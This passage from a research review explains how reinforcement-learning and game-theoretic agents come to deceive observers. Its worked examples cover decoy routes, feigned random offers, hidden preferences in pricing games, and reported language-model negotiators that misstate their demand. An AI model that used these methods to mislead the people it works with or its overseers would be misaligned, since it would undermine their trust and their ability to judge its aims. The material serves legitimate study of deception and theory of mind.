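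*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) instead rewards an agent for correctly predicting what other agents believe. The bonus is the negative of the prediction error, which the training procedure can calculate because it has access to the other agents' beliefs. In the paper's game, two cooperating agents try to be near a target landmark and keep an adversary away from it. The adversary does not know which of two landmarks is the target and has to learn this by watching the two agents.

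With the bonus, the cooperating agents' reward rose from 2.21 to 2.76, and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. Each cooperating agent drifted to a different landmark, and in some episodes they swapped places. When only the adversary had the bonus, it moved more decisively and its reward improved to −14.01. The bonus favours neither true nor false beliefs in others, so the game's conflicting payoffs must determine how the agents use their better predictions. The results are preliminary and come from one simple game.

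### Hiding a destination

Deceptive path planning is a more specialised field that studies agents travelling to a secret destination. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin. The observer judges a destination more likely the more the remaining distance to it has shrunk since the start. They call a step deceptive if the real destination is not the single most likely one, and they call the last such step the path's "last deceptive point".

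However clever the route, the convoy has to give itself away eventually. Let a be the distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two. Suppose the convoy is on the shortest route between the decoy and the real destination, at distance x from the latter. The two look equally likely when

x − a = (c − x) − b

which gives

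x = (c + a − b)/2

If the real place and the decoy are both 10 km from the start and 12 km from each other, then x is 6 km, and no path can fool this observer about these two places within 6 km of the real one. If the decoy is instead 14 km from the start, x falls to 4 km, so a more distant decoy can hide the real place for longer. With several decoys, the smallest x is the limit.

Masters and Sardina compared four strategies with the shortest path on 50 problems based on video game maps. The table shows the average path cost and the share of paths that were deceptive at three points on the way to the limit.

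| Strategy | Path cost | Deceptive at 10% | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Go to the decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go straight to the last deceptive point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Same, but favour the decoy when routes tie | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Same, but avoid every step that gives the goal away | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

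Complete deception therefore made the path only about 15% longer, compared with 74% for a detour via the decoy. Both figures are for an observer that does not expect deception. Masters and Sardina note that a person would rule out the decoy as soon as the convoy passed it without stopping, while the automated observer would still be fooled. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, extends the approach from routes to planning problems in general.

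*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a reinforcement learning agent that hides from an observer which of several reward functions it is pursuing. The general objective is (1 − ω) × reward + ω × deception, where ω is the weight on deception. Solving this directly requires knowing how the observer thinks, so the paper proposes two methods that don't need an explicit model of the observer. Both start from an agent that has already learned the value Q of each action under the real reward function and under several false ones.

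For each reward function, the ambiguity model adds up how far the agent's past actions fall short of the best ones. It then gives each function a probability proportional to exp(−shortfall), assuming all were equally likely at the start. For example, if the path so far is perfect for the real goal but two steps too long for the only false one, the real goal has a probability of 88%. Among actions that still make progress towards the real goal, the agent picks the one that leaves this distribution most uncertain. It also drops false goals that have become implausible, because trying to keep every goal plausible makes it zigzag. The probabilities in effect stand in for an observer's beliefs, so this method depends more on the observer than that of Strouse and colleagues does.

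The irrationality model instead gives each action the score

(1 − α) × value for the real goal + α × irrationality

where irrationality is high if the path makes little sense for any of the goals. At α = 0 the agent is honest.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on navigation maps and in the game Pacman. The ambiguity model took shorter paths, while the irrationality model hid the goal better but with α = 0.5 sometimes took a path more than four times as long as the honest agent's. The researchers scored deception as the probability an automated observer gave to the most likely false goal minus the probability it gave to the real one. The average score was −0.24 for the honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity model, −0.13 for a mild irrationality model and −0.009 for a stronger one. Even with the most deceptive agent, the observer on average gave the real goal slightly more probability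 than the most likely false one.

They also showed 69 people parts of paths and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. People guessed less accurately than the automated observer, even when the agent was honest. Early on, they tended to think an honest agent was heading somewhere else, perhaps because the warning made them suspect a trick.

### Observers that learn

An observer who watches the same convoy every week can learn its habits. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of observer in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, over 400 episodes on maps with five possible destinations. The observer was a neural network first trained on honest paths. In each episode, it saw the first 40% to 60% of a path and gave each destination a probability. It then saw the whole path and the real destination, and updated itself.

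The ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues did well at first, but its routes hardly changed, and the observer learned to recognise them. An agent that adjusted its policy after each episode also became less effective, because it was always reacting to an observer that had since improved. The method of Cao and colleagues adds a second level of training, which adjusts the agent's starting policy every two episodes to account for how the observer has been learning. This agent kept the observer's belief in the real destination lowest throughout, although its paths were slightly longer. In a further test, pirates chased the agent to wherever the observer thought it was going. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slower for the agent trained with Cao and colleagues' method.

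This makes hand-crafted objectives less attractive, since the agent now needs the observer's predictions after every episode. The objective also has two parts that can conflict. On arrival, the agent earns a bonus proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the observer gave to the real destination. The agent also receives a penalty when the observer's beliefs are far from uniform over all five destinations. If the observer is certain of a wrong destination, the agent earns the whole bonus but also receives a large penalty. The relative size of the two terms therefore helps determine whether the agent learns to mislead the observer or just to confuse it.

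The designer may also have to decide when the agent turns towards the real goal. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) penalises the difference between the agent's distances to the real and false goals, which keeps the agent close to the line midway between them. A schedule then determines when the agent turns by shifting weight from this penalty to progress towards the real goal.

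### What the designer has to fix in advance

Strouse and colleagues suggest their method for expensive robots and financial trading, where practising against other agents could be dangerous or costly. With a positive β, the same term can make a robot's intentions easier for people to follow. The method can also offer security that a misleading signal cannot, because a misleading signal depends on the receiver having a mistaken model. If actions carry no information about the goal, no observer, however sophisticated, can use them to guess the goal better than chance.

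But the designer has to choose the sign and size of β before the agent meets anyone, and the best choice depends on who that will be. In the house example, suppose lukewarm buyers always leave early, and a designer trains only the behaviour of keen buyers. The objective contains the $5,000 value of a long visit and a price per bit, but nothing about the seller. If a keen buyer lingers with probability q, the average value of the visit across both types is 2,500q, and the information revealed is

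I(q) = H(q/2) − ½H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. Maximising 2,500q + βI(q) gives q = 1 at β = 0, q = 2/3 at β = −$2,500 per bit, and q = 0 at −$5,000 or beyond. The table shows how far ahead a keen buyer then ends up on average, against a naive ToM(0) seller and against one that knows the buyer's policy.

| β, per bit | Information revealed | Gain against naive seller | Gain against informed seller |
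|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| −$2,500 | 0.46 bits | $36,667 | $36,667 |
| −$5,000 | 0 bits | $60,000 | $20,000 |

Complete secrecy is the best of the three policies against the naive seller and the worst against the informed one. The informed seller asks $500,000 anyway, like the ToM(2) seller, so the keen buyer gains nothing by giving up the tour. At −$2,500, most keen buyers linger, so a short visit still suggests a lukewarm buyer. After a short visit, the informed seller lowers its probability that the buyer is keen to one quarter and asks $460,000. Keen buyers who leave early therefore get a lower asking price because the others linger.

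The designer could try several values of β against a particular seller and keep the best one, but that would require access to the seller or a model of it, which the method was meant to avoid. An agent that plans by predicting how the seller will respond, like the buyer in Alon and colleagues' work, doesn't need β, but its choices are only as good as its model of the seller.

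## How does a buyer that only maximises its own payoff come to hide its preferences?

Alon and colleagues place a buyer in a shop with an apple on one side and an orange on the other. The buyer takes one piece of fruit, the seller watches and sets its prices, and the buyer then has to buy a second piece. The buyer gets no reward for hiding its preferences, and the seller gets none for discovering them. Even so, a buyer that can predict the seller's prices sometimes starts with the fruit it likes less.

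### The game and its payoffs

The game has three stages:

1. The buyer walks to one item and eats it. The item is free apart from the effort of the walk. If it is worth r(i) to the buyer and lies at distance d(i), the buyer earns r(i) − d(i).
2. The seller, which saw the choice and knows both distances, sets a price m(i) for each item. It does not know what either item is worth to the buyer.
3. The buyer buys one item at the seller's price and earns r(i) − m(i). The seller earns m(i).

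If i₁ is the item the buyer takes first and i₃ is the one it buys, the totals are

buyer: r(i₁) − d(i₁) + r(i₃) − m(i₃)  seller: m(i₃)

In the talk *Mindgames*, co-author Peter Dayan (2023) traces the simulation to work by Julian Jara-Ettinger and others on how people infer what someone wants from the effort they make. Alon and colleagues added a seller that can use this inference against the buyer.

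The game is also simplified so that the two values sum to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. A buyer that values the apple at 3 therefore values the orange at 7, and a seller that charges 6 for the apple must charge 4 for the orange. So the seller has only one unknown to estimate and one price to choose.

The constraints also make the conflict between the two agents easy to see. Suppose the apple is worth r to the buyer and the seller charges m for it. Buying the apple gains the buyer r − m. Buying the orange, which is worth 10 − r and costs 10 − m, gains it m − r. The buyer picks the better of the two, so its gain in the last stage is the distance between r and m. A seller that knew r would price the buyer's favourite just below its value, and the buyer would gain almost nothing.

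### Five agents, two objectives

The ToM(−1) buyer treats its two choices as separate problems. In the first stage, the value of taking item i is

Q(i) = r(i) − d(i)

and in the last stage it is r(i) − m(i). The buyer then applies the softmax rule, which for two items is

P(apple) = σ( (Q(apple) − Q(orange)) / T )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and a higher T means more noise. Because of the constraints, the difference between the two Q values in the first stage is 2(r − d), where r and d are the apple's value and distance. The naive buyer is therefore more likely to take the apple whenever it is worth more than the walk.

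Alon and colleagues set their noise parameter to 0.5, but they call it an inverse temperature in one place and a temperature in another. If the temperature is 0.5, a buyer takes an apple worth 6 at distance 5 about 98% of the time. If the inverse temperature is 0.5, it does so only 73% of the time. The first reading fits their remark that a naive buyer is almost certain to take the apple in this case.

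The ToM(0) seller assumes that it faces this naive buyer. It starts from a flat prior, in which every apple value from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and updates on the item a that the buyer took:

p₀(r | a) ∝ P₋₁(a | r, d) p(r)

Here P₋₁ is the naive buyer's policy. If the buyer walked 8 steps for an apple, the seller concludes that the apple is probably worth at least 8 and charges just under that. In general, it chooses the apple price m that maximises its expected revenue under this belief:

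m · P(buys apple) + (10 − m) · P(buys orange)

Alon and colleagues give a version of the formula that counts revenue from one item at a time. Applying that version to each item separately can give prices that do not sum to 10, so the formula above counts revenue from both items.

The ToM(1) buyer uses the seller's calculation as part of its own. For each item it could take, it works out what the seller would then believe, what prices the seller would set, and what it would buy at those prices:

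Q₁(i) = r(i) − d(i) + Σ P(buys j) · (r(j) − m₀(j | i))

The sum runs over both items j, and m₀(j | i) is the price the ToM(0) seller would charge for j after seeing the buyer take i. Only the first choice can be strategic, because the seller has set its prices by the last stage and every buyer then behaves like the naive one.

The ToM(2) seller updates its belief in the same way as the ToM(0) seller, but it assumes that the buyer follows the ToM(1) policy:

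p₂(r | a) ∝ P₁(a | r, d) p(r)

The ToM(3) buyer uses the same formula as the ToM(1) buyer, with the ToM(2) seller's prices in place of m₀.

None of these formulas rewards an agent for hiding, revealing or learning anything. All three buyers have the same payoffs, and both sellers maximise the same revenue. The ToM(1) buyer uses the seller's belief only to predict a price. If prices were fixed, that belief would make no difference, and the buyer would go back to taking whatever was worth the walk. Alon and colleagues place their work in the "reward is enough" tradition of Silver and colleagues, who argue that complex behaviour can arise from maximising reward alone. They calculate mutual information only to describe the resulting behaviour, whereas Strouse and colleagues made it part of the objective.

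### Why take an apple worth 0.5?

In a simplified version of the model, a buyer loves oranges. The apple is worth 0.5 to it and lies at distance 1, while the orange is worth 9.5 and lies at distance 9. The agents choose without noise. This example is an illustration, not one of Alon and colleagues' own simulations.

The naive buyer takes the orange, because 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 is better than 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The ToM(0) seller concludes that the orange is worth between 9 and 10 to the buyer. At 9, it is sure to sell the orange. A higher price would make some buyers in that range switch to the apple, which would then cost less than 1. At 9.5, for example, half would switch and the average revenue would fall to 5. The seller therefore charges 9, and the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.0.

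If the buyer takes the apple instead, it gives up 1.0 at once. The seller now concludes that the apple is worth somewhere between 1 and 10. At an apple price of m, the probability that the buyer will choose the apple is (10 − m)/9, and the probability that it will choose the orange is (m − 1)/9. The expected revenue is

[m(10 − m) + (10 − m)(m − 1)] / 9 = (10 − m)(2m − 1) / 9

This is highest at m = 5.25, which makes the orange price 4.75. The buyer pays about half the price that the honest choice would have led to, and its total is −0.5 + 4.75 = 4.25.

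Part of this gain comes from the seller's mistake. The seller thinks that a buyer that took the apple cannot value the orange above 9, which is false. To separate this mistake from the effect of hiding, suppose that the seller knows every buyer would take such a close apple, and so ignores the choice. Its belief stays flat between 0 and 10, and the expected revenue is

[m(10 − m) + (10 − m)m] / 10 = m(10 − m) / 5

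This is highest at m = 5, so both items are priced at 5 and the buyer's total is −0.5 + 4.5 = 4.0.

| First choice | What the seller concludes about the orange | Orange price | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Worth 9 to 10 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| Apple, which the seller ignores | Worth 0 to 10 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Apple, which the seller takes at face value | Worth 0 to 9 | 4.75 | 4.25 |

The buyer gains 3.25 by taking the apple, of which 3.0 comes from information reduction and only 0.25 from the seller's false belief. Among buyers that value the apple at less than 1, the gain from information reduction varies between 2 and 4, while the gain from the false belief is always 0.25.

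If the seller meets buyers with every possible apple value equally often, it earns an average of 5.4125 from naive buyers and 4.9875 from ToM(1) buyers that it takes for naive ones. If it recognises the trick, it earns 5, recovering only 0.0125 of the 0.425 it lost. The recovery is small because the seller still can't tell which buyers like oranges, even though it no longer draws the wrong conclusion from the apple.

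The total of 4.0 depends on how the seller would respond if a buyer took the orange. If the seller ignored that choice too, the buyer could walk to the orange, pay 5 for the next one and finish with 5.0. In the noiseless version, no ToM(1) buyer takes an orange at distance 9, so Bayesian updating does not determine what the seller should believe if one does. The example assumes that the seller would read the choice as a sign of liking oranges and charge at least 9, leaving the buyer with at most 1.0. This assumption is reasonable if choices are slightly noisy, because buyers that value the apple at almost nothing lose least by taking the orange and so are the most likely to take it by accident.

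With that assumption, the behaviour is also a pooling equilibrium, in which all buyers take the apple and the seller charges 5 for each item. In the house example, hiding earned keen buyers nothing once the seller understood them, because a seller who couldn't tell buyers apart asked for the high price anyway. The fruit seller, when it can't tell buyers apart, charges far less than an orange lover would pay, so an orange lover benefits from hiding its preference even when the seller knows that buyers do this.

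### What the simulated buyers and sellers do

Alon and colleagues ran the noisy version for the full range of values and distances. Their ToM(1) buyer departs from naive behaviour in three ways.

The most obvious example of hiding is the decoy choice in the worked example. When the apple is up to about 2 away, the buyer takes it however little it likes apples. The noiseless version gives nearly the same limit, 1.8. Beyond this distance, the buyers that most prefer oranges start to lose more by walking to the apple, which they value less, than they save on the price.

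The buyer also becomes more reluctant to take a distant item that it likes. A naive buyer is indifferent about taking an apple at distance 7 when the apple is worth 7, while the ToM(1) buyer is indifferent only when it is worth about 7.5. Suppose the apple is worth 8 and choices are again noiseless. If the buyer takes the apple, it gains 1, and the seller then charges 7 for the next apple, for a total gain of 2. If it takes the orange instead, it loses 1, but the seller then charges only 4.25 for the apple, so the total gain is 2.75. The noiseless version exaggerates this reluctance, putting the point of indifference at 8.4 instead of 7.5.

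The third change appears when both items are at distance 5, a region that Dayan calls "a bit more bizarre". A naive buyer would almost always take an apple worth 6, but the ToM(1) buyer takes it only about half the time because, without noise, either first choice leads to a total payoff of 1.25. If the buyer takes the apple first, it gains 1, then faces an apple price of 6.25 and gains another 0.25 by switching to the orange. If it takes the orange first, it loses 1, then gains 2.25 by buying the apple for 3.75. The two choices also tie for every other apple value between 3.75 and 6.25.

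The ToM(2) seller expects this. When the apple is very close, the seller learns nothing from seeing the buyer take it and keeps the two prices equal. As the distance grows, taking the apple as a bluff requires a longer walk, and the seller raises the apple price, though more slowly than the distance increases. Once the apple is farther away than the orange, the seller infers that a buyer who still walks to it must really like apples, because a ToM(1) buyer would normally use the closer orange as a decoy.

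The table applies the noiseless rules to four distances. The information column gives the mutual information between the buyer's valuation and its first choice. The prices are what the seller charges for an apple after the buyer has already taken one. Buyers whose options are tied choose at random.

| Distance to apple | ToM(−1) buyer takes it if worth more than | ToM(1) buyer takes it if worth more than | Information, ToM(−1) and ToM(1) buyers | Apple price, ToM(0) and ToM(2) sellers |
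|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (always takes it) | 0.47 and 0 bits | 5.25 and 5.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.88 and 0.64 bits | 5.75 and 5.41 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.25 (tied from 3.75) | 1 and 0.75 bits | 6.25 and 6.25 |
| 7 | 7 | 8.4 | 0.88 and 0.64 bits | 7.00 and 8.38 |

The ToM(2) seller therefore gives less weight to choices that a strategic buyer would make anyway and more weight to those that such a buyer would avoid.

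Alon and colleagues describe the ToM(3) buyer as cornered, because the ToM(2) seller would charge a high price for the buyer's favourite item if the buyer went back to taking it openly. The ToM(3) buyer mostly copies the ToM(1) buyer, with a few small new tricks when the items are at similar distances. In the noiseless version with the apple at distance 3, moving from ToM(−1) to ToM(1) changes the choice of about 14% of buyers, and moving on to ToM(3) changes the choice of another 5%. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in games like this one.

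### Hiding, skepticism and error in bits

Alon and colleagues apply their three information measures to these results. The mutual information I(r; a) between the buyer's preferences and its first choice is highest for the naive buyer when the items are equally far away, because its preferences then divide its choices most evenly between them. The ToM(1) buyer reduces it considerably, especially when one item is close. The ToM(3) buyer's figure is slightly lower still at some distances. Between distances 3 and 7, it also tends to fall where the ToM(1) buyer's rises, and vice versa. Alon and colleagues interpret this as the ToM(3) buyer restricting information wherever the ToM(1) buyer would reveal more. That may describe the result, but the ToM(3) buyer only compares payoffs and never calculates how much it reveals.

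A skeptical seller shows up as a small change in belief:

D( p(r | a) ‖ p(r) )

This figure should be compared with a baseline, because even a trusting seller learns little from an unsurprising choice. In the noiseless version, taking an apple at distance 1 moves the ToM(0) seller's belief by 0.15 bits and doesn't move the ToM(2) seller's. At distance 3, the beliefs move by 0.51 and 0.26 bits. But at distance 7, the ToM(2) seller's belief moves more, by 2.62 bits compared with 1.74 for the ToM(0) seller. Alon and colleagues plot this measure only for the closer item, which buyers are more likely to take, so the plot shows the ToM(2) seller's distrust but not the choices that it trusts more than the ToM(0) seller does.

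The last measure is the error in the seller's model of the buyer, which for a ToM(0) seller and a ToM(1) buyer is

D( P₁(a | r, d) ‖ P₋₁(a | r, d) )

The divergence is large for this pair and much smaller between a ToM(2) seller and a ToM(3) buyer, whose policy is close to what the seller expects. Alon and colleagues use the divergence to measure how effective the deception is, but it does not translate directly into payoffs. In the worked example with T = 0.5, the ToM(0) seller expects this buyer to take the apple about 12% of the time. The buyer nearly always takes it, so the divergence is about 3 bits, but the seller's false belief raises the buyer's payoff by only 0.25. Without noise, the divergence would be infinite and the gain would still be 0.25.

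### What the simulation leaves out

The buyer and seller meet only once, so the buyer has no reputation to protect and the seller cannot learn from its mistakes. The buyer also has to buy something in the last stage, even at a loss.

The seller sees the buyer's first choice perfectly and knows the distances. Alon and colleagues suggest studying how much a buyer would pay to hide its choice and how much a seller would pay to see it. In the worked example, a buyer that could take the orange unseen would finish with 5.0 if the seller then charged 5, so it would pay up to 0.75 for privacy. They also suggest letting the seller choose where to put the items. In the noiseless version, a ToM(2) seller earns 5.0 on average from ToM(1) buyers when the apple is at distance 1, and about 5.6 when both items are at distance 5. The seller would therefore have a reason not to put one item right by the entrance,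 where a buyer loses little by picking it to mislead the seller.

All the results use a flat prior. If the seller already suspected that most customers like oranges, it would set different prices, and the split in the worked example would change. Alon and colleagues argue that their measure of skepticism would still work. A choice that confirms what a trusting seller already thought makes the seller more certain, so the KL divergence is above zero, but if the seller considers the choice uninformative, the divergence is zero.

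Each agent also assumes that its opponent is exactly one level below it. Alon and colleagues attribute this assumption to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, but the original framework lets an agent consider opponents at every lower level. Such a seller could put some probability on a naive buyer and some on a strategic one, and would presumably discount an apple choice less than the ToM(2) seller does. The ToM(2) seller is certain that the buyer is strategic, so it is just as suspicious of an honest buyer. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes the losses this kind of mistake can cause. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon's later summary of this research, lists having the right model of the other agent and adjusting the depth of reasoning as two unsolved problems.

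Deep reasoning also takes a lot of computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that solving an interactive POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With no limit on steps, no algorithm can solve every case. The fruit game avoids this difficulty because it has only two choices and one unknown number.

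Approximations may help in larger games. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, trained neural networks to suggest which hypotheses were worth checking. In their test, an agent, Bob, either helped or hindered another, Alice, who wanted to put two particular blocks together. To work out Bob's aim, an observer had to infer what Bob thought Alice wanted. The method considered only six of the 90 combinations of goals and was about as accurate as a full search. The network's own guesses about Alice's goal were right only about 17% of the time, so it worked mainly by narrowing the search. More theoretical work by Sane and colleagues puts a limit on how much an agent can lose by approximating second-order reasoning, meaning reasoning about what others believe about beliefs.

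The simulation includes no human participants, and Alon and colleagues leave open how closely people would follow its predictions. They cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels. Dayan illustrates this with a newspaper contest in which about 1,500 *Financial Times* readers tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Many chose 33, which is two-thirds of 50, or took the same reasoning one step further and chose 22. The average was about 19, so the winning number was about 13, and anyone who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium, the lowest allowed number, lost.

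*Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2023) tested whether people disguise their tastes from a pricing algorithm. The researchers offered American participants a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5, and participants knew that a statistical model would set their price from their answers to a survey. One group answered questions about financial risk, and the other rated film genres. The researchers had trained the model on answers from people who had no reason to lie, so it resembled a ToM(0) seller.

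Compared with those people, the risk group changed its answers to seven of the ten questions, and the film group to two of ten. Only the risk group lowered the model's estimate of what its members would pay, which got them lower prices. Both groups wanted a cheap ticket, but it is much easier to guess how a model will use answers about risk than a rating for horror films. This supports the idea that hiding depends on being able to predict what the observer will infer. The experiment is a weaker test of the rest of the simulation, because the model never began to discount people's answers and a false answer took no more effort than a true one.

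Language models show a similar pattern without a fixed hierarchy of reasoning levels. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models played buyers and sellers bargaining in a supply chain, and an automated coder classified the buyers' messages and private reasoning in 2,150 negotiations. Buyers with high demand posed as low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns on average, while buyers with low demand posed as high-demand buyers in only 1.3%. Theory predicts this difference, since a seller that recognises high demand can charge more. However, the coder judged intent to mislead from what the buyers wrote, so these percentages do not measure how much the sellers' beliefs changed.

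## What happens over repeated play, and when an agent misjudges its opponent?

The fruit seller saw one choice and set its prices once. When two agents meet repeatedly, a deceived receiver gets more evidence about the sender and can refuse to cooperate. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates a repeated ultimatum game in which a planning sender deceives a naive receiver for 12 rounds. The simulations also show what a suspicious receiver loses when its opponent is simpler than the receiver thinks.

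### Twelve rounds of offers

In each round, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers a share of it, a, to the receiver. If the receiver accepts, the sender keeps the rest. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. Each agent also has a threshold, the least it is willing to receive, so an accepted offer gives them payoffs of

sender: 1 − a − s  receiver: a − r

where s is the sender's threshold (0.1 or 0.5) and r is the receiver's (0 or 0.35). Neither agent knows the other's threshold. Both maximise their total payoff over the 12 rounds, with each round counting 1% less than the one before, and neither gains anything from manipulation as such. They follow softmax policies with T = 0.01, so they nearly always take the action they consider best. The researchers ran each pairing with 20 random seeds and averaged the results.

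There are two kinds of ToM(−1) sender. The random sender makes offers at random and ignores the responses. The threshold sender starts by offering nothing and raises its offer after each rejection, up to the most it is willing to give. Once the receiver accepts an offer, this sender never offers more than that again.

The ToM(0) receiver considers three possible senders: a random one, a threshold sender with s = 0.1 and a threshold sender with s = 0.5. It starts by giving them equal probability. If it identifies a threshold sender, it rejects low offers to push later offers up. For example, if offers rise in steps of 0.1, a receiver with r = 0 can reject five offers from a sender with s = 0.5 and then collect 0.5 in each of the remaining seven rounds, for a total of 3.5. Rejecting offers doesn't change what a random sender does, so the receiver accepts anything from it above the receiver's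 own threshold.

### Posing as a random sender

The ToM(1) sender would therefore like the receiver to think that its offers are random. Its planning leads to the following sequence:

1. The sender simulates the receiver's inference. A threshold sender would open with 0, so the receiver will interpret any other opening offer as a sign of a random sender.
2. The sender opens with an offer of between 0.1 and 0.4.
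3. The receiver updates its belief. With 11 possible offers, a random sender opens with 0.1 one time in 11, while a threshold sender does so about one time in 22,000. The receiver's belief that the sender is random jumps from 33% to 99.9%.
4. The sender drops to the lowest offer that the receiver will accept and repeats it. The receiver keeps accepting, because it sees no point in bargaining with a random sender.

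If the sender settles on 0.1, a receiver with r = 0 collects little more than 1.2 over the whole game. The sender may give up a little at the start by offering more than it has to and recover it later, like the buyer that walks to an apple it doesn't want.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) measured the sender's advantage in a similar game with slightly noisier agents (T = 0.1). On average, the ToM(1) sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when s was 0.1, and 70% more when s was 0.5. The receiver never changed its behaviour in response.

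### Why more evidence does not help

A person would probably become suspicious after a few identical offers. A random sender would make the same offer 11 times in a row only about once in 26 billion games. But a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of 11 offers, including one that repeats the same offer, so the ToM(0) receiver does not count the repetition as evidence against a random sender.

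Bayesian updating only compares the possibilities on the receiver's list, which are a random sender and two threshold senders. The receiver can learn that the random sender fits the evidence better than the other two, but it cannot learn that all three are wrong. The true sender, which plans by predicting what the receiver will infer, is not on the list, so the receiver cannot identify it even after 12 rounds of evidence.

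Adding the ToM(1) sender to the list would make the receiver a ToM(2) receiver, and then a ToM(3) sender would be missing.

The receiver's list of possible sender types also determines which tricks will work. Imitating a random sender works because the receiver stops bargaining when it thinks the sender is random. Alon and colleagues note that removing the random sender from the list would not prevent deception if the receiver treated some other type in a way that benefited the deceiver. If the receiver treated every type alike, the sender would gain nothing by imitating any of them.

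### A receiver that misleads in return

The ToM(2) receiver does consider ToM(1) senders, so it recognises that a random-looking first offer may be a trick. In the fruit game, the ToM(2) seller could respond only by changing its prices. In this game, the receiver also has a hidden threshold, which the sender tries to infer from the receiver's responses.

A ToM(2) receiver with r = 0 therefore rejects low offers, as a receiver with r = 0.35 would. The ToM(1) sender infers that it is facing the more demanding type and improves its offers. The tactic works mainly on senders with s = 0.5, because those with s = 0.1 already make better offers. The sender is wrong for the same reason as the ToM(0) receiver. It considers only ToM(0) receivers, and among those, one with a high threshold best explains the rejections.

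The sender still keeps the larger share, because it never has to offer more than 0.4. At that offer it keeps 1.5 times as much as it gives away, compared with nine times as much at an offer of 0.1. Deeper reasoning reduces the receiver's disadvantage in this game but does not remove it.

### Mistaking a simple sender for a clever one

The ToM(2) receiver's suspicion slows it down when the sender really is random. It needs about five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, compared with two for the ToM(0) receiver, because it has to rule out a ToM(1) sender that is only pretending to be random.

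The receiver loses more against an ordinary threshold sender. A ToM(1) sender posing as random would open with at least 0.1, so the receiver does not interpret very low offers as a trick. The only other type it considers is a random sender, so it concludes that it is facing one and accepts most offers. The threshold sender improves its offers only after a rejection, so they stay low. A few rejections would show the receiver that this sender responds to pressure, but it has no reason to test a sender it takes to be random.

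The ToM(2) receiver ends up much like the deceived ToM(0) receiver, although no sender has tried to deceive it. In principle it has the information needed to handle a threshold sender, because its model of the ToM(1) sender includes a ToM(0) receiver, which in turn has a model of threshold senders. But it uses that information only to predict what a ToM(1) sender will do.

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* suggests this as a possible mechanism for paranoia. On this view, a paranoid person may reason too deeply about simple behaviour, for example by concluding that a friend who didn't wave back had planned to snub them. The researchers predict that people with high paranoia will misjudge simple partners but do as well as anyone else against deceptive ones. They propose testing this with computer partners, but the paper contains only simulations.

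### When choices are noisier

The results so far depend on agents acting predictably. In runs with T = 1, agents choose much more randomly. A threshold sender opens with 0.3 about 11% of the time and a random sender 9% of the time, so an opening offer of 0.3 lowers the receiver's belief that the sender is random from 33% to 30%. At T = 0.01, the same offer would make the receiver almost certain that the sender was random.

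The ToM(0) receiver can now barely identify any sender. It still tends to take the ToM(1) sender for a random one, but with less confidence. The ToM(2) receiver now mistakes a truly random sender for a ToM(1) sender that has a low threshold and chooses erratically. It still overestimates the sender's sophistication, but it no longer interprets the randomness as a trick.

The researchers conclude that random behaviour makes the receiver suspicious only if the receiver thinks it is deliberate. This fits the simulations, although they compare only two temperatures in detail. An earlier pilot with fewer rounds and somewhat noisier agents gave similar results.

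### Estimating how deeply the other agent reasons

A receiver could avoid some of these losses by considering several levels at once, or by adjusting its own level as it learns about the sender. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested the second idea on language models that had to cooperate. In one game, two agents each chose between two options in each of 15 rounds and earned 5 points whenever their choices differed. The researchers started each game with matching choices, so at least one agent had to switch for them to score.

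When one agent reasoned exactly one level deeper than the other, the pair scored the maximum of 75. Two agents that each expected the other to switch scored 0, because both stayed where they were. An adaptive agent, which tracked the level that best predicted its partner's choices, averaged at least 70 with every fixed-level partner.

Two adaptive agents had more trouble with each other. When each always used the level that had predicted best so far, they kept adjusting in step and so scored 0. When they instead picked a level at random, favouring those with better records, they averaged 64 to 68 points. Depth mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the models' choices more random. Mismatched pairs then averaged 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74.

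These partners shared the same payoffs, so neither had a reason to disguise how deeply it reasoned, but an opponent in the ultimatum game might well have one. The adaptive agent also considers only three levels of reasoning, so it would still not consider the possibility of a partner outside that range.

### Noticing that no model fits

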